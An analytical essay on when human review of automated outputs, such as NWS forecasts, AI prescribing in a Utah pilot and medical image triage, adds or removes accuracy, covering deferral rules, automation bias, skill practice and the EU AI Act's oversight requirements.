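On 8 April 2026, the National Weather Service office in Billings, Montana, warned readers that its forecast beyond day four had "little to no human intervention (per NWS policy)" and told them to use it with caution. The Hill's *Reorganization, other changes loom for NWS* (2026) covered the wider changes two weeks later, and a blog reposted the article as *National Weather Service Potential Staff Cuts* (2026). A user called Newman linked to the office's original text in a forum thread started by EWR757 (2026).

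Manikin and Rudack gave the clearest public account of the policy a week after the Billings note. The National Blend of Models supplies the forecast for days four to seven, with only minor central edits, and the agency plans to pursue a similar national process soon for the first three days. The formal rules are less clear. Alan Gerard, a retired government meteorologist, wrote in *Challenges for the NWS* that the agency had not updated its written directives to match its reorganisation, and that employees were unsure whether the old ones still applied.

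The agency's stated reason is to free forecasters to work on dangerous weather and advise officials. For example, forecasters in Albany, New York, used to update the forecast every four hours for roughly the next 12 hours. *Changes to NWS Operations for 2026* (Main, 2026) reports that they now update it only if it has gone significantly off track, and spend more effort explaining the range of possible outcomes. *From Vision to Value* (Graham, 2026) sets out the director's plan for "demand-based" staffing, with more forecasters working beside emergency managers and other partners.

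Staff losses make it hard to tell how far this reasoning drove the change, though the idea is older than the losses. UGA Extension's *Changes to the National Weather Service could affect forecasts* (2016) reported that some employees already feared the agency would sacrifice local detail for consistency. Graham was promoting his plan to place forecasters in emergency centres in January 2025, before the cuts began, according to Harvey's *Trump cuts derail plan to put meteorologists on front line of disasters* (2025). The agency then lost more than 600 employees. That April, it signed an agreement with the union that prepared for fewer forecast updates fine-tuned by specialists because of "severe shortages" of staff, according to SEJ's *Weather Service Prepares for ‘Degraded Operations’ Amid Trump Cuts*. Friedman reported that offices that used to tailor their forecasts a few times a day might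 do so only once.

Harvey (2026), in *National Weather Service in ‘transition’ as hurricane season begins*, reported that by June 2026 the agency had hired about 274 people but was still more than 300 short of its staffing at the start of 2025. A union official warned that the reorganisation could bring further cuts, and the agency denied planning any. An agency would have had reason to adopt this policy either if it trusted its guidance or if it could no longer fill its shifts.

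Troy Kimmel, a meteorologist who used to teach at the University of Texas, objected that good forecasting requires checking each model's performance every day, and worried that local forecasters would lose their role in forecasts more than a few days ahead. Evidence at those ranges, from the Weather Prediction Center in 2012 and later from Australia, mostly contradicts his view. Nobody has shown that local edits improve the current blend.

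Newman complained that the blend had done badly in the previous winter's snowstorms. On the day a storm began in late February, the Mount Holly office was reportedly still forecasting 18–24 inches for the western part of its area, where nobody got more than 5. This is an anonymous critic's account of one storm. It also concerns the first day of the forecast, when local forecasters could still make edits, so they may have relied too heavily on the blend. That makes it a weaker argument against the existing policy than against extending it to the first three days, when forecasters can add more. In Australia's Black Summer, for example, edits improved forecasts of extreme heat at that range.

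No published scores appear to isolate the effect of the change. Simply comparing forecasts from before and after April would not isolate it either, because the agency also upgraded the blend on 5 May, with what the National Weather Service called somewhat mixed results for temperature, and changed the temperature correction again in July. Some offices were also launching weather balloons late or missing launches, which could affect the models. Gerard told Harvey that his analyses showed the agency's global model becoming less accurate between 2024 and 2025, while the agency said it saw no overall decline caused by the balloon schedule. A better test would be for a few offices to keep editing days four to seven without publishing the edits, so that the agency could score both versions of the same forecasts. The managers in Winnipeg offered their staff a similar arrangement after automating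 in 2001.

### What people do with the time saved

The agency's argument depends on forecasters using the saved hours for more valuable work, but while offices are short-staffed, those hours may simply cover for vacancies. The cuts sidelined the plan to place forecasters in emergency centres. The agency is trying to revive it, but Harvey reports that filling posts in the forecast offices comes first. Gerard points out that short-staffed offices cut back on training, research and outreach.

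Operators who move people to choosing models also need to score those choices. Manikin and Rudack call the choice of hand-set weights in the National Blend "very subjective", and the developers are now trying to improve it with performance measures. Local forecasters had the same difficulty choosing between two MOS products, but a poor weight in the National Blend affects the whole country. Forecasters at the Weather Prediction Center also choose among models for rain, and in 2012 they only tied with an automatic combination.

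The best evidence for automating reviewers' methods comes from Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, which tested its forecasters' methods for mountain winds and then automated them. People can also set limits on what a model may do, but participants in Yan's study tended to avoid that decision by mostly choosing "ask".

### Choosing which cases people see

Operators can let the model decide most cases and pass the rest to a person, rather than end review altogether and lose whatever people still do well. Computer scientists call this deferral. The Swedish MASAI trial used a related method to decide which mammograms needed a second reader.

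C. K. Chow worked out a simple rule in 1970. A classifier answers when its confidence is above some threshold and otherwise declines. This ignores how well the person who receives the declined cases will do. David Madras and colleagues in 2018, and Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag in 2020, therefore designed systems that take both parties into account. If the person's time is free and all errors cost the same, the best rule is to pass case x to the person when

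P(person right given x) > P(model right given x)

If the reviewer's time has a cost, the gap between the two probabilities has to be large enough to justify it. A hypothetical set of 1,000 cases shows why the reviewer's accuracy matters.

| Model's confidence | Cases | Model right | Person right |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 800 | 784 | 752 |
| Medium | 150 | 120 | 129 |
| Low | 50 | 28 | 25 |
| All | 1,000 | 932 | 906 |

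An operator who sends the person only the 50 cases with the lowest confidence gets 929 right, fewer than the model alone, because those cases are hard for the person too. Sending the 150 medium-confidence cases instead gets 941 right. The person is less accurate than the model overall, but reviewing this 15% of the cases still adds nine correct answers.

Mozannar and Sontag trained the model and the rule for handing off cases together, by treating "pass this to a person" as one more answer the model could give. The model can then concentrate on cases that people tend to get wrong. The method needs a record of people's decisions on cases with known answers, which many operators don't have.

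Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues tested a system of this type, CoDoC, on medical images in 2023. It learned from past cases when to rely on an AI's score and when to defer to clinicians. On breast screening data from the UK, it produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual double reading without missing more cancers, and cut clinicians' workload by 66%. On chest X-rays for tuberculosis, it helped with three of the five commercial AI products they tried. The tests used old cases, so the clinicians had made their decisions without knowing that an AI would sort the cases.

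Elizabeth Bondi and colleagues found in 2022 that people judging wildlife photographs did better when they were told that the AI had deferred to them but weren't shown its answer. This fits Agarwal and colleagues' calculation that radiologists should read most of the uncertain X-rays without the AI's prediction.

A better model can also erase the gain from deferral. In the invented example, deferral would become slightly harmful if a new model got 132 of the medium cases right instead of 120. Shi and colleagues' results suggest that sometimes there may be no workable deferral rule.

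### Loosening review in stages in Utah

An operator can also withdraw review gradually. In a state-approved pilot that began in Utah on 5 October 2026, an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Becker's Hospital Review* reported that month that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

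This is a sensible place to try it because most mistakes with a cream or gel would be mild and reversible, although the AI could still mistake another skin disease for acne or recommend something unsuitable in pregnancy. But the reported thresholds are numbers of patients, which don't measure error. The important figures are how many mistakes the physicians find and how many would stop the pilot from moving to the next stage.

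Even perfect results would leave much doubt. If physicians find no serious errors among the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. An AI that made a serious error in 2% of cases would have a 13% chance of completing the first stage without one. With 500 patients, a regulator could be confident that the rate was below 1% only if physicians had found no more than one serious error. If the rate were 1%, a later sample of 20 prescriptions a week would contain an error in fewer than one week in five.

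A physician who sees the AI's choice before approving it may accept a prescription they would not have written, so a high approval rate could make the AI look better than it is. Having physicians prescribe independently for some of the first 100 patients would be more informative. The second stage could also end before anyone knows how the patients fared, because topical acne treatments usually take six to twelve weeks to work and a busy service could reach its 500th patient sooner.

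Five hundred patients are also too few to show whether the physicians add value, unless they add a lot. If the AI is wrong for 5% of patients, the physicians have 25 errors to correct. Correcting 20 of them while changing 5 right prescriptions to wrong ones would be convincing evidence that the physicians help, but correcting 12 and introducing 8 new errors would not.

A regulator could instead set the highest error rate it would accept and work out how many patients it needs to check. For a limit of 1%, it would need to check 299 patients and find no errors. It would restart the count whenever the company changed the model.

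### Judging first

If reviewers adopt the model's mistakes when they see its answer, an operator can ask them to decide before seeing it. In a 2021 experiment with 199 participants, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways of making people think before accepting an AI's advice, including having them answer before they saw it. As a group, the three designs made people less likely to follow wrong advice than simply showing them the advice with an explanation. However, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most.

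Deciding before seeing the AI's answer can also make people less willing to accept it. In a 2022 experiment by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong, and less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. The order made little difference to the physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial of GPT-4.

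A reviewer's unaided first answer may be most useful if the reviewer doesn't make the final decision. Software can combine it with the model's answer, using weights based on past cases, as Agarwal and colleagues' formula did for chest X-rays. The operator can also use the recorded answers to track how well people do without help. But someone has to work through every case in full, so an operator might ask for a first answer only on a sample, or on the cases where people's answers still improve the result.

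### Practice without the model

Bosart wanted forecasters not to lose their skills through disuse. To prevent the same problem in aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines in 2013 to have pilots fly manually when conditions allow. The National Weather Service has long trained forecasters on a simulator that replays data from past storms. A simulator can also show reviewers rare failures that they might otherwise see once in ten years.

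There is good general evidence that practice helps people keep their skills. In 1998, Winfred Arthur and colleagues pooled earlier experiments on skill loss and found that people lost more skill the longer they went without using it, and more on mental tasks than on physical ones. It is less clear how much practice a reviewer of AI output needs, or whether practice on selected cases helps them spot a plausible error during a normal shift. The fastest recoveries, in Snellman's region and in the Northern Territory, came after forecasters saw their scores.

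Reviewers can practice without making the released output worse. A reviewer can work through one case in 20 without the model, then see the model's answer and, later, the correct one. The operator still releases the model's version as usual, so the practice takes only the reviewer's time. But practice can't make reviewers add value again if the model has become better than people at the task. Even a forecaster at their best may predict hurricane tracks less accurately than Google DeepMind's model.

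### Reasons other than accuracy

The Met Office, Britain's national weather service, intends to keep its forecasters involved. Steve Ramsdale, its fellow in operational meteorology, discussed why human expertise still matters in *Beyond the forecast* (2026). Kirstine Dale, its chief AI officer, told Tech Monitor that people are still needed to interpret unprecedented events and validate results. The Met Office says that a team of experienced meteorologists advises on changes to model output, and that others work alongside air traffic controllers, road managers and the armed forces. Its *Confidence gap presents a potential challenge for AI weather forecasts* adds that meteorologists will continue to fine-tune forecast details and that staff are taking data science courses.

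The strongest part of this case concerns unprecedented events, where a model trained on past weather has the least to go on. But people also have less to go on, and these statements include no scores showing that forecasters do better. The case also rests on public trust. In a survey reported by TechRadar's *Met Office finds most of us still won't trust an AI weather forecast* in August 2026, 11% of people said they were very confident in machine-learning forecasts, compared with 30% for traditional methods. That is a reason to introduce AI forecasts carefully and explain them well, but it doesn't show that editing improves them. The public might also be less reassured if they knew that an edit had made the forecast worse.

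Accountability is a more general reason to keep a human reviewer. Someone who is refused a loan or given the wrong drug should be able to reach a person who can explain the decision, change it and answer for it. This works only if the reviewer has enough time and authority. In 2019, Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. A reviewer who has ten seconds per case and whose manager dislikes delays is in that position.

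Forecasters also pass on knowledge that isn't in the forecast. An emergency manager may need to know which of two evacuation plans worries the forecaster more, and will find it easier to ask someone they have worked with before. At his 2025 confirmation hearing, Neil Jacobs, who heads the weather service's parent agency, cited these local relationships as a reason to staff the service's offices.

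The third reason is to have someone who can take over when the model fails. But the cases of the pilots and the Polish endoscopists suggest that a person who mostly approves a machine's work may not be ready to replace it.

None of these reasons requires routine edits. An operator who wants accountability should give someone the authority to stop the system and the records to investigate it. An operator who wants people ready to take over if the system fails should pay for them to practice. Asking a reviewer to check thousands of outputs a week is a poor way to get either. The main exception is when a reviewer reliably catches rare disasters, a benefit that an average score would miss.

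### When oversight gives false comfort

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, thinks that requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some required that officials keep their discretion to override the algorithm, and some required "meaningful" human involvement. Green argued that the evidence gives little reason to expect people to provide the oversight these policies require. They defer to algorithms when they shouldn't and often override them for bad reasons.

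Policies that require human oversight can let a government adopt a faulty or contested algorithm and answer its critics by pointing out that an official makes the final decision. The official's presence makes the algorithm look safe without correcting its faults, and when something goes wrong, the official is blamed instead of the people who bought or built the system. Green proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to show that it suits the decision and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would have a chance to review both.

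The strength of this objection depends on how often oversight fails, which varies. The judge in the Wisconsin bail trial mostly did better than the computer would have done alone, so removing the judge would have been a mistake. But only a trial could show this, which supports Green's remedy. If people can't correct a dangerous system, an agency may have no good reason to use it at all, so Green's argument doesn't imply that the agency should keep the algorithm and drop oversight.

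The Billings note had some merit because it let readers know that nobody had checked the forecast beyond day four in any detail. They would have known less if a forecaster had simply passed the guidance along under their own name.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The purpose is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The system must enable overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to

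- understand what it can and can't do, and watch for signs of malfunction;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as lifts and toys. Public weather forecasts are not on the list of high-risk uses.

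Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that someone be able to override an output, but not that someone approve each one. Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The rules are stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, where two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

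An operator whose reviewers add error could probably lawfully end case-by-case review of many high-risk systems, but it could not end human oversight. Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires operators to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to follow the provider's instructions. If those instructions allow it, an operator could replace a reviewer who checks every output with people who monitor error rates, examine samples and can stop the system. If the instructions require a person to check each output, dropping that check would breach the Act, even if the check made decisions worse. In that case, the operator would do better to show the provider its paired scores and ask for new instructions.

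Other laws may still require human involvement. The EU's data protection law, which already applies, gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. There are exceptions, but when one rests on a contract or the person's consent, the person can still demand human intervention. A reviewer in name only may not satisfy this law either, since the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

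Article 14 contains no test of whether the overseer improves the results. A provider could give a reviewer clear information, a warning about automation bias and a working stop button, and the reviewer could still make the output worse. The Act's stated aim of minimising risk gives an operator a good argument for changing that reviewer's job, but only if the operator has kept the unreviewed outputs and can show that the review did harm.
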